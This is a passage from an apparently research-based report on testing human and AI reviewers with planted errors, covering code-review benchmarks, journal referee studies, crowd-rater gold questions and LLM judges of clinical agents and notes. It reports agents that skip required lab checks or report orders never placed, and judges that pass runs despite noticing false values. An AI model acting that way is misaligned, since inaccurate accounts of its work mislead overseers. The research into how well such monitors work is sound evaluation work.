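Some benchmarks avoid planting errors by compiling natural ones from several sources. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), which GitHub released in October 2026, uses representative pull requests from GitHub and an answer key drawn from multiple sources. As with other collections of natural errors, nobody knows how many errors all the sources missed.

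GitHub used ReviewBench, which has 219 pull requests, to decide whether to combine models from different companies. Pogorelec reports that at a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the known critical bugs, while the best setup with only one of them caught 61.3%. The search for the best combination also included the single-model setups, so, as 송 notes, the combined result could not have been worse than the best single-model result. Some of the 4.9-point gain may therefore come from having more setups to choose from.

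An answer key pooled from the findings of the reviewers under test can favour those reviewers. If A and B, the two critics who each independently catch 60 of 100 errors, supply the whole key, it will contain the 84 errors that at least one of them caught. Each will score 60 out of 84, or 71%. A newcomer with the same ability will catch about 50 of the 84, or 60%. The newcomer will also find about 10 of the 16 errors missing from the key, and a scorer who treats the key as complete will count those as false alarms. Pooling therefore helps the critics whose outputs shaped the test, whereas adversarial filtering hurts them.

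Shared blind spots inflate the pooled scores further. If the 100 errors are again half easy and half hard for both critics, A and B will together find only about 75, and each will score 80%. If they always catch the same 60 errors, both will score 100%.

Because Litvak had planted the errors, the seven deletions that all the AI systems missed could be identified. A pooled key, compiled from the systems' own findings, would have left out those seven, and the best system's score would have risen from 71% to 76%.

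The overlap between reviewers' findings gives some indication of how many errors the pool of reviewers has missed. The total can be estimated with the error-seeding formula, using A's findings in place of the planted errors. A and B each found 60 errors, and 36 were on both lists, so the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, which is correct. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. But if some errors are hard for both critics, the lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low. In the example with easy and hard errors, about 45 are on both lists, and the estimate falls to 80. The method is least reliable when reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which is also when the pool misses the most.

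Scoring rules can at least avoid penalizing a reviewer for finding a real error that isn't in the key. Hollon (2026), in *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench*, describes an unrelated benchmark of the same name by LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI agents. Its key comes from comments by the company's trusted reviewers. A correct finding that isn't in the key counts towards an agent's precision but not towards its coverage, which is LangChain's name for the catch rate. Someone has to verify each new finding, but precision is then meaningful even if the key is incomplete. Qodo instead extends the key. It planted defects in 100 pull requests, then added any natural errors it noticed in a final check, for a total of 580 issues. As with Aardvark's 92%, one catch rate for the whole list doesn't separate natural errors from planted ones.

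A program's later history can also reveal natural errors. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) starts with a bug that developers eventually fixed, traces it back to the pull request that introduced it, and asks a reviewer to examine that pull request. The original bug report and the fix serve as the reference error. The key can therefore include bugs that the original reviewers missed, but not bugs that nobody has reported yet.

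## Testing human raters with planted errors

In the late 1990s, researchers at two medical journals tested referees by sending them manuscripts with planted errors. Without such a test, an editor may not learn that a referee missed an error until a reader complains about the published paper. The hundreds of referees who took part found, on average, about a third of the serious errors or fewer.

### What journal referees missed

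In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and inserted eight weaknesses into its methods, analysis and interpretation. They sent it to 420 referees and received 221 reports. Some referees could see the authors' names and some couldn't, and some had to sign their reports. The average referee commented on two of the eight. Group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1, so neither hiding the names nor requiring a signature made a noticeable difference. Smith (1997), the journal's editor at the time, reported in *Peer review: reform or revolution?* that nobody found more than five and that 16% found none.

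For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious manuscript describing a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine. It contained 10 major errors, such as unsound methods, and 13 minor ones, such as made-up references. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent it to all 262 of its referees, and 203 returned a review. These reviewers found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. The 117 who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, while the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. Spencer (2013), in *The problem with peer review in scientific publishing*, reports that 41% of the referees wanted the manuscript accepted, but most of them had asked for revisions first.

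Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training would help. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published clinical trial papers, and sent the papers one at a time to about 600 *BMJ* referees. After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-study package of exercises, and a third had no training. On the first paper, the referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, with little difference between the groups. The table gives the averages for the other two papers.

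| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Exercises | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Training helped referees find almost one more error in the second paper, which they received two or three months later. On the third paper, about six months after that, the groups no longer differed significantly once the researchers adjusted for scores on the first paper. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, concluded from the available trials that training may slightly improve error detection.

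Seniority doesn't seem to make people better reviewers. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 referees with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics did not predict better reviews, and referees with less than ten years' experience did slightly better than more experienced ones. Even combined, the background information predicted ratings barely better than chance. However, the editors were rating ordinary reviews, which can be good for many reasons besides finding errors.

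### The limits of one altered manuscript

The average of two or three errors is a fair measure of what the referees told the editor, but it may understate what they noticed. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some referees stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper. Rejection was the right recommendation for all three papers, and a referee who has found a fatal flaw in how a trial assigned its patients has little reason to list eight more problems. A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), found that referees reported biased assignment of patients more often than any other error. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it.

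The results also depend on the manuscript. The untrained referees found 27% more errors in the third paper than in the second. The third paper's errors may have been easier to find, although some of the weaker referees had also dropped out after the first paper, and those who remained may have improved with practice. The second paper was apparently harder than the first, so if Schroter and colleagues had only compared the exercise group's scores before and after training, they would have underestimated the immediate benefit.

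The same errors can be easier to find in one version of a paper than in another. Science News' *Journal bias* describes an experiment in which the surgeon Seth Leopold's team used two versions of a fictitious paper on antibiotics after surgery. One version reported that a treatment worked better than the alternative, and the other reported no difference. The two had identical methods sections and the same five errors in the same places. Referees found an average of 0.85 errors in the version with no difference and 0.41 in the version with a positive result. Raters of model answers might also read less critically when they like the conclusion. If so, an experimenter who planted errors only in disappointing answers would overestimate how many errors raters catch.

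A single manuscript is an especially poor way to rank individual referees. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the standard deviation of the scores on Schroter and colleagues' first paper as 1.9 errors. If every referee had had the same 29% chance of catching each of the nine errors, independently of the others, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so luck could account for up to half of the variance in the scores. One referee could easily have found one error while an equally good referee found four.

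A score on one manuscript does carry some information about a referee, though. *Reliability of Editors' Subjective Quality Ratings of Peer Reviews of Manuscripts* (Callaham, Baxt and colleagues, 1998) compared the number of flaws that 124 referees reported in a fictitious manuscript with editors' ratings of their ordinary reviews. The correlation was 0.53, and highly rated referees reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. This is some of the better evidence that skill at finding planted errors goes with skill in everyday reviewing, although nobody knows how many natural errors the referees missed in their ordinary reviews.

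None of the three experiments included a control paper without planted errors. Godlee and colleagues could have sent the original paper to some referees and counted how many objected to passages that had no planted weakness.

### Test items hidden in paid work

Companies that pay people to label data routinely mix in test items with known answers, often called gold questions, and compare each rater's answers with the recorded ones. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) explains that a program can do the scoring because the right answers are fixed in advance. The company can then retrain or remove raters who do badly, discard their work, or pay a bonus to those who do well.

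The simplest items only check whether a rater is reading. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, included comments that told raters to select particular answers. It used about ten of these checks per 100 items in the qualifying test, five in the pilot and three in the main round. Raters had to pass at least 80% of the checks in the qualifying test. One rater passed two out of three and had to leave. With only three checks, an 80% threshold allows no mistakes, so a rater who normally passes 90% of checks would fail 27% of the time.

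Other checks resemble planted errors more closely. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, tested human raters with answers written to deserve a low rating on a particular quality, such as logic. The researchers removed raters who repeatedly failed to give a low rating, and had others redo their work. Accuracy on these checks was over 97% in the final data, partly because the people who failed them had been removed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a much larger collection of people's preferences between model answers. During training, 9.4% of the raters' tasks were attention tests. The researchers removed more than 350 raters who failed several quality checks. During the main phase, they asked raters to give a written reason for 28% of their choices.

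Preferences are difficult to test because careful people may disagree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a rater who pays attention to a share θ of the items and picks at random on the rest. If an attentive person would choose the recorded answer with probability *q*, the rater chooses it with probability

> θ*q* + (1 − θ)/2

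If *q* is 0.6 because people are divided about which answer is better, a fully attentive rater will match the record 60% of the time, and one who attends to only half the items will match it 55% of the time. It would take hundreds of questions to tell them apart. If *q* is 0.95, the figures are 95% and 72.5%, and a few dozen questions are enough. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend questions whose answers are highly certain. They also recommend making the questions look like ordinary items, and found that such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than explicit instructions to select a given answer.

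An answer with a planted error can meet both requirements, especially when the rater has to compare it with the original. But if the error is subtle, attentive raters will also miss it, which lowers *q*. Obvious errors are better for detecting inattention, and subtle ones for measuring skill. A company that dismisses people for missing subtle errors will lose some of its careful raters.

Many raters can miss even obvious errors. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 people to mark mistakes in short, model-written descriptions of hotels. Each person checked eight descriptions and two test items, one of which promised views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the raters passed, even though passing added £4.60 an hour to their base rate of £8. Experts examined 60 of the passages that raters had marked and found no mistake in 32.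 The researchers suspected that raters had marked facts they couldn't quickly find in the source text. They still had to use the ratings because they lacked the resources to produce enough of their own.

### When raters recognise the test

Hidden test items stop working once raters can recognise them. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), raters can work together to identify gold questions and give them more attention than the rest. A rater who checks every test item they recognise and guesses on everything else would have an excellent record and earn a bonus, even though the guessed answers would be worthless.

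Raters often recognize test items because they repeat. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that raters notice and flag questions from a small pool when they come up again. It also cites a rule of thumb that the number of test items should be the square root of the number of labels a rater provides, or 20 for a rater who labels 400 items. If 500 raters share the same 20 items, someone will soon publish a list of them.

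Tampering can supply new test items, because an injector can put a different error in every answer. But raters may learn which kinds of error the injector tends to plant. If every planted error is a changed number, they can pass the test by checking only numbers. Raters may also discover the tampering itself, as some of Schroter and colleagues' referees did when literature searches showed them that the papers were altered versions of published ones. A few assumed that a published paper must be good, while others realised that somebody had corrupted it and looked harder for errors.

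An employer can also tell raters which items are tests and show them the right answers afterwards. This doesn't measure how raters work when they think nobody is checking, but it can teach them what to look for.

### Threat image projection and rare errors

Airport security tests screeners during live work with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' real bags. The software reveals an artificial threat only after the screener responds, whether or not the screener noticed it. This prevents searches for items that aren't there. Airports use the results to assess and train screeners. Like the artificial aircraft that inspired Weinberg, the pictures also help keep people alert.

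People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is a good reason to plant errors in the outputs that raters check. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

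Experts in their normal workplace show the same effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. A test in which half of the answers contain planted errors may therefore overestimate how well a rater will do in ordinary work, even if the planted errors perfectly imitate natural ones. Rarity lowers a reviewer's precision even when their abilities stay the same, but here the abilities that the test measures change too.

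Laboratory results suggest that planting many errors would keep raters more alert to natural ones but also increase false alarms. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that rarity mainly made people less willing to report a target, rather than less able to distinguish one. Making targets more common should make people more willing to report one, including when none is present.

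Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers contain natural errors, and a company adds 1,000 answers with planted errors, raising the share of answers with errors from 1% to 10%. If raters behaved like the volunteers who searched pictures for tools, they would miss 16 of the natural errors instead of 30. The company would have paid for 1,000 extra reviews to catch 14 more natural errors, and would also have more false alarms to investigate. These numbers are only an illustration, because reading an argument is very different from searching a picture. The benefit would also disappear if raters learned to look only for the kind of errors that were planted.

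Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people stay willing to report targets during longer periods when they were rare. An employer could similarly begin each shift with a set of answers containing planted errors, without planting errors in the rest of the work. It is not yet known whether this would help people who rate model answers.

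### People and models on the same errors

Planted errors allow a direct comparison between people and models because both can review the same material. In *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Gertz and colleagues (2024) put 150 errors into 100 radiology reports and left another 100 unaltered. The errors included omissions, misspellings and confusions of left and right. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors. Senior radiologists averaged 89.3%, while less senior specialists and trainees each averaged 80.0%. The best radiologist caught 94.7%, significantly more than GPT-4. The fastest human reader took about 25 seconds per report, and GPT-4 took less than four.

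Half of the reports had errors, which probably made the radiologists more vigilant than they would be in a hospital, where errors are rarer. A model that reads each report in a new conversation has no access to the previous ones, so a long run of correct reports can't make it less likely to catch the next error. The comparison may therefore have overstated how well radiologists would do relative to a model in practice.

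At the end of 2024, doctors still had an advantage over models on mistakes that required more medical judgement. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tested models including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on clinical texts with errors in matters such as diagnosis and treatment. Two doctors who reviewed some of the same texts did better overall. By contrast, CriticGPT had caught far more planted bugs than paid programmers earlier that year. All of these models are now old, so the results are better evidence about the people than about current models.

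A model that passes a test item still needs further testing. On the hotel descriptions, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, two models from early 2025, both passed the check that three-quarters of Schmidtová and colleagues' raters had failed. But o3-mini then marked far too few mistakes in the ordinary descriptions, although those it marked were accurate. An error obvious enough to expose an inattentive person may not test a model at all, because the model reads every word.

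### Deceiving the reviewers

Hidden tests usually involve some deception, and reviewers may resent it. *Peer review: some questions from Socrates* (Martyn, 2011) discusses the experiment with eight weaknesses in an imaginary conversation between Socrates and an editor, who recalls that a few referees felt tricked and wrote angry letters. Socrates replies that the purpose should have mollified them, since the experiment was meant to improve the selection of papers at a journal to which many of them also submitted work. That is a reasonable defence of testing referees, but it doesn't show that the test had to be hidden from them. One group in that experiment didn't know it was taking part in a study, and the researchers found no significant differences between the groups. Schroter and colleagues told all their reviewers that the papers were part of a study, and had approval from an ethics committee.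 Leopold's team warned referees that they might receive a test manuscript in the following year and let them opt out, but didn't identify the manuscript when it came. A similar warning would suit paid raters, who have more to lose than referees because a failed test can cost them their income. Schmidtová and colleagues limited that risk by paying the base rate to everyone who finished, including those who missed the error that placed the Hudson River in Dubai.

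## Testing AI judges with planted errors

AI systems can now write research papers faster than people can check them. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, describe 1,000 economics papers that their system produced between January and April 2026, each estimating the effects of a policy such as a tax or a subsidy. Hiring experts to review them all would have cost too much, so the two economists wanted to use language models instead. They first had to find out how many errors the models would miss.

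### Economics papers with one known error

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott compiled a catalogue of the errors research papers can contain, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), and used it to test critics. Each paper in the main test has one known error, and each paper in a smaller test has two. They presumably planted these errors, since research papers don't naturally come with exactly one or two.

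The critics improved quickly. In early 2025, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, caught about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models caught about five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%. Over the past year, the lowest cost of catching half of the errors fell about 90-fold.

The 99% catch rate applies only to papers with one known error, of a kind in the catalogue, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim is complete. The rate drops when a paper has more than one error. If it stayed at 99% for each of two errors, regardless of whether the critic caught the other, the critic would catch both in 98% of papers. The critics may look less hard once they have found something serious, as some journal referees do. Their stated confidence was too unreliable to show which papers still needed a human reviewer.

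Most papers may contain several errors. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* that the two economists also ran an AI critic on the 1,000 papers as originally written. The critic flagged errors in every paper and severe errors in 842. These flags are useful only if most of them are correct. An expert assessed the precision of Codex 5.5, the best model when the economists chose it, so the precision result and the 99% catch rate are for different models.

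Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, was less impressed by how models handled genuine flaws in economic theory. He concluded that a competent person working with a leading model could do better than current peer review, but that AI could not yet refute a theory alone. A model made it easier to check a suspected flaw, but a person still had to work out where to look. This doesn't prove that natural errors are harder to find than planted ones, because the paper came out in June 2026, the month before Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%, and a gap in a theoretical argument is a different problem from a mistake in a statistical study.

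### Agents that skip a blood test

A judge may also have to assess an AI agent's actions. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used a benchmark in which agents work with simulated hospital records. In one kind of task, the agent looks up a patient's magnesium level and orders a supplement if the level is low.

Ghafouri began with 193 correct runs, each a record of everything looked up, ordered and reported. Two AI agents produced 137, and the rest followed a script. Every run had to pass the benchmark's grader and a stricter checker. The grader compares answers with a key and applies rules to the orders. The checker examines the steps, including whether the agent retrieved a required lab result before placing an order.

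A program then made 416 faulty copies, each with one error of a known type. If the program changed a dose that the final answer mentioned, it also changed the answer to match. If an edit made the agent look up the wrong patient, the program reran the lookup and inserted the real response. It also made 60 copies with sham edits, such as an extra zero at the end of a decimal. These edits had little effect on the judges' verdicts.

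The judges were six open-weight models released in 2025. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they marked 56% of the correct runs as failures. They did the same to about the same share of the faulty runs, so their verdicts did not help tell the two apart. Showing them the agent's actions lowered the false alarm rate to around 40%, and adding the responses from the hospital records lowered it to 7%. With the responses, a judge could compare a reported blood result with the actual one.

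Showing judges the agent's reasoning didn't improve their results overall, and it made misreported values harder to detect. Some of the planted errors were in the reasoning, so a judge could have read the false value there and believed it.

The table shows the share of planted errors that each method caught when the judges had the full record of the run, including the agent's reasoning.

| Planted error | Number | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
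|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Order that ignores a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
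| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader missed all 38 skipped laboratory checks but caught every other planted error. An agent that orders the right supplement without looking at the blood test gives the same answer and places the same order as one that checks it. The grader's 91% is also of little use outside the benchmark, because there is no answer key for a new patient.

The checker and the judges don't need an answer key. An error counted as caught if either the checker or a majority of the judges reported it, and together they caught 97% of the errors. The judges caught all the wrong codes and the checker caught none, but the checker caught twice as many misreported values as the judges did. This test can't measure how many false alarms the checker would add, because Ghafouri had used the checker to select the correct runs, so none of them could fail it.

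False alarms also inflate the judges' 95% on skipped checks. To correct for them, Ghafouri took the share of faulty copies that the judges failed and subtracted the share of the original, correct runs that they failed. For errors involving missing steps, the difference was at most 74 percentage points, so the judges must have failed at least a fifth of the correct runs from which Ghafouri made the skipped-check cases.

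Judges sometimes noticed a misreported value but passed the run anyway. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a faulty run, and nine acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. A critic that wrote the same explanation would have got credit for catching the error, but a judge that passes the run does not. Medical training didn't help MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 adapted for medicine, which missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges missed none.

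Ghafouri also looked for natural errors in the agents' unmodified runs. Of the 587 runs that the grader had passed, the checker flagged nine, or 1.5%. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never retrieved the laboratory result that would justify the decision. Agents therefore skip laboratory checks even when nobody plants the error, and the grader misses those cases too. Among all 1,260 runs, including those that the grader had failed, a quarter broke at least one of the checker's rules. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and orders that the agent reported but never placed, all of which resemble the planted types. The checker can only find errors for which it has a rule, so it would miss any others.

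When errors are this rare, most of a judge's warnings would be false. Ghafouri calculated that 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct at a base rate of 1%, and 63% at a base rate of 5%. At 1.5%, about a third of its warnings would be correct.

### Facts missing from a clinical note

The order that depended on the skipped blood test was still in the record, but a fact missing from a written note may leave no such clue. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. In three earlier audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes.

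Fox and colleagues needed clean notes to remove facts from, but couldn't find any. They compared 98 notes written by clinicians, drawn from two public collections, with the consultation transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The notes averaged about eleven discrepancies in one collection and seven in the other, so the researchers had models list the facts in each transcript and repair the notes to match.

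Removing a fact was also difficult, because the same fact can appear several times in a clinical note. An allergy might appear in the patient's history and again in the reasons for choosing a drug. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed, usually because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. Their main test had 293 notes with one omission, 202 with one added or altered statement, and 112 clean controls.

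They first compared each judge's score for a flawed note with its score for the clean version. On their scale, 1 means the judge always gave the flawed note the lower score, and 0.5 means it did no better than guessing. Eight variants of a simple judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered statements but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

The researchers' explanation is that an omission gives the judge nothing to check. When a note says that a patient takes 50 mg of a drug, the judge can look for the dose in the transcript. To notice that the note leaves out an allergy, the judge has to go through the transcript, decide which facts belong in a note, and search the note for each one. Asking the judge "Is anything missing?" requires all of these steps without spelling them out.

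In practice a judge sees one note without a clean version to compare it with, and the simple judges were almost useless under that condition. The best of the judges that gave a score flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones. Two variants that gave a yes-or-no verdict flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones. Rewording the instructions, asking the judge eight times and having a program search for a better prompt didn't solve the problem.

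Two methods that replace the open question with a series of specific ones worked better. In the longer method, one model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another model removes doubtful entries and grades each fact by importance, and a judge then checks the note for each fact. The note fails if any critical fact is missing. This method caught 24.6% of the omissions with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. The shorter method puts similar instructions in one prompt and lets the model reason. It caught 36.9% of the omissions with a false alarm rate of 6.2%, and cost about a tenth as much.

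In a smaller test, a judge that saw the list of facts but still gave one score for the whole note improved from 0.57 to 0.63. Requiring a separate verdict on every fact raised the result to 0.79. How the program combined those verdicts also mattered, because a typical list had about 38 facts and one missing fact hardly changed the average. With the false alarm rate set at 2.1%, averaging the verdicts caught 7.6% of the omissions, while failing any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%.

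Even these methods missed most of the omissions. They did worst on 57 notes where the researchers had removed the main statement of a fact but left a restatement elsewhere. The longer method caught none of these and the shorter one caught four. Some readers wouldn't call such a note faulty, since it still contains the fact. Fox and colleagues reply that the restatement is usually under a different heading, where a doctor may not look. Excluding these notes would raise the catch rates to about 31% and 44%.

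People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as other planted errors. The doctors caught only a quarter to a third of either kind.

### From constructed notes to real ones

Fox and colleagues made two comparisons to check whether their results depended on having constructed the errors themselves. In one, the best simple judge reviewed 300 texts from MEDEC, the collection of clinical texts on which doctors had outperformed models in 2024. It scored 0.83 on these physician-curated errors, compared with 0.94 on statements the researchers had added or altered. The score could be lower because the MEDEC texts have no transcript, so the judge had to rely on its medical knowledge. MEDEC also contains no omissions.

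The other comparison used 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. A panel of models had verified at least one omission in 87 and no error in the other 174. The researchers first applied both methods with the same rules as before for failing a note.

| | Step-by-step method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed notes with an omission that failed | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Constructed clean notes that failed | 2.7% | 6.2% |
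| Real notes with a verified omission that failed | 51.7% | 85.1% |
| Real notes with no verified error that failed | 22.4% | 44.2% |

Both catch rates were higher on real notes than on constructed ones, but the judges had not become better at finding omissions, because their false alarm rates rose proportionally more. The ratio of the catch rate to the false alarm rate fell from about 9 to 2.3 for the step-by-step method and from about 6 to 1.9 for the single prompt.

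Real notes leave out many small things, while each constructed note was complete except for one planted omission. The step-by-step method found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note and 1.1 per constructed note. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be genuine omissions that the panel did not count. In a separate experiment, the share of real notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict the standard was.

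Much of the problem was that the threshold had been chosen using planted errors. On constructed notes, the single prompt gave nearly every clean note 10 out of 10, so the researchers could fail anything lower. But only 56% of the real notes without a verified error got a 10. With a threshold chosen on the real notes, the prompt caught 32.2% of notes with omissions at a false alarm rate of 5.2%, again a ratio of about 6, so the judge could still tell notes with omissions from those without a verified error. A hospital would need a set of its own notes to choose a better threshold.

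The step-by-step method failed 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those 45 it identified a fact that the panel had verified as missing. The researchers matched the facts by their wording, so the count of 34 is approximate.

### Full marks for a wrong dose

Checking a list of facts can also miss errors about things that aren't on the list. Medical benchmarks often score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular question. A judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and a program adds up the points. For the paracetamol answer, a rubric might award points for warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol and for mentioning warfarin. If an injector raised the daily limit from eight tablets to ten, the answer would still meet both criteria and keep its full score.

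Farrow and colleagues tested how often this happens. Their injector chose from 13 types of medical error, including wrong doses, invented studies and failure to send a patient to hospital. Two models had to agree that a type suited the answer before another model wrote the error, without seeing the rubric. A program checked the edits, and a further model checked that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment. The benchmark's usual judge then scored the original and altered answers separately.

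On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. HealthBench separated the original and altered answers best, with 0.599 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Because ties count as half, the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the altered answer did. HealthBench Professional, a smaller benchmark, was close to chance. It has about two criteria per question, compared with about eleven in HealthBench, so its rubrics are less likely to mention the altered fact.

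A better judge wouldn't necessarily fix this. Farrow and colleagues rescored some of the HealthBench answers with two other models, and ties were still the most common result. Criteria that named the relevant fact did help. In a separate test with ready-made pairs of correct and false answers, rubrics with detailed factual criteria scored 0.792 on the hardest pairs. Without those criteria they scored 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

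Rubric writers can anticipate some mistakes, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait, but they can't list every wrong dose or invented study that might appear in an answer. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each of their 13 error types, the judge caught 90.6% of the invented studies. But it also flagged many real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

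They had more success with their fact-checker, which splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each. They tried it on 380 pairs in which the rubric had given the original and altered answers the same score. The fact-checker extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the altered answers and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. This rate is hard to interpret because the fact-checker also flagged more than half of the unverified originals.

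### Why some scores are near perfect and others near chance

Much of the difference depends on both the type of error and how the judge looks for it. An open question about accuracy works well for catching a false statement in a clinical note but badly for catching an omission. Checking the note against a list of expected facts works well for omissions but badly for false statements. On added or altered statements, the average from Fox and colleagues' step-by-step method scored only 0.66, well below any of the simple judges, because an invented symptom doesn't remove any fact from the list. A rubric misses an invented study for the same reason. A thorough review would therefore need to check whether the evidence supports the answer's claims, and then whether the answer omits anything important in the evidence.

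Judges need access to the sources to detect some errors. Ghafouri's judges couldn't detect a misreported blood result until they saw the real one. Access alone isn't enough, since Fox and colleagues' judges had the whole transcript and still missed most omissions.

The date of the model clearly matters in the CRED results, which compare successive models on the same type of task. The clinical studies provide less evidence about current models. Ghafouri's judges date from 2025, and Fox and colleagues did not let their simple judges reason. Allowing one of them to reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but its score on other errors also rose, so the gap between the two remained. A different family of models also showed this gap, though one of its simple judges caught about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms.

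Length is a less likely explanation, because critics caught nearly all the known errors in economics papers, which are much longer than clinical notes, while judges missed most omissions in the notes. Length could still make a given error harder to find. To test that, researchers would need to plant the same error in shorter and longer versions of one text.

The number of errors also matters, at least in the economics papers. Ghafouri and Fox and colleagues planted only one error in each run or note, so their catch rates may be too high for work with several mistakes. Litvak planted ten in each psychology paper, which may be one reason the best system there caught 71% rather than 99%. Another is how Litvak chose the errors. The first set was too easy to separate the models, which would have had near-perfect scores on it, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting information as well as altering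 it.

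## How planted errors differ from natural ones

Litvak made the test harder by changing which errors to plant. Every injector chooses, deliberately or not, what goes wrong, how badly, where and how often, but nobody makes these choices for natural errors. Planted and natural errors can therefore differ in several ways at once, and we can't tell which difference caused a gap between a reviewer's scores on the two.

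| | Typical planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Whatever the injector thought of | A few common types and many rare ones |
| Severity | Serious enough to be worth planting | Anything from trivial to disastrous |
| Size and location | One short passage | Anything from one character to the whole approach |
| Number per answer | One, or another fixed number | None, one or many |
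| Base rate | Often half of the answers | Often much lower, sometimes much higher |
| Fit with the surrounding text | Added to text that a model wrote without the error | Written together with the rest |

The bugs that McAleese and colleagues planted were more severe than the natural bugs raters had caught. Real clinical notes left out more facts than the ones Fox and colleagues constructed.

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the types of planted and natural mistakes in solutions that turn a planning problem, such as how many lorries to send to each depot, into equations and code. Experts listed 83 types of mistake, and the researchers planted one mistake at a time in correct solutions to make 1,266 faulty ones. They also had 13 language models attempt the same 484 problems and asked experts to label all 6,292 results. Mistakes in the objective, the quantity to be maximised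 or minimised, account for 18 of the 83 types but only 4% of the labels that experts gave to the models' own mistakes. A test that weighted every type equally would therefore reward a reviewer for finding mistakes that models seldom make. The models' solutions could also contain several mistakes at once, unlike the planted ones.

### Errors that agree with their surroundings

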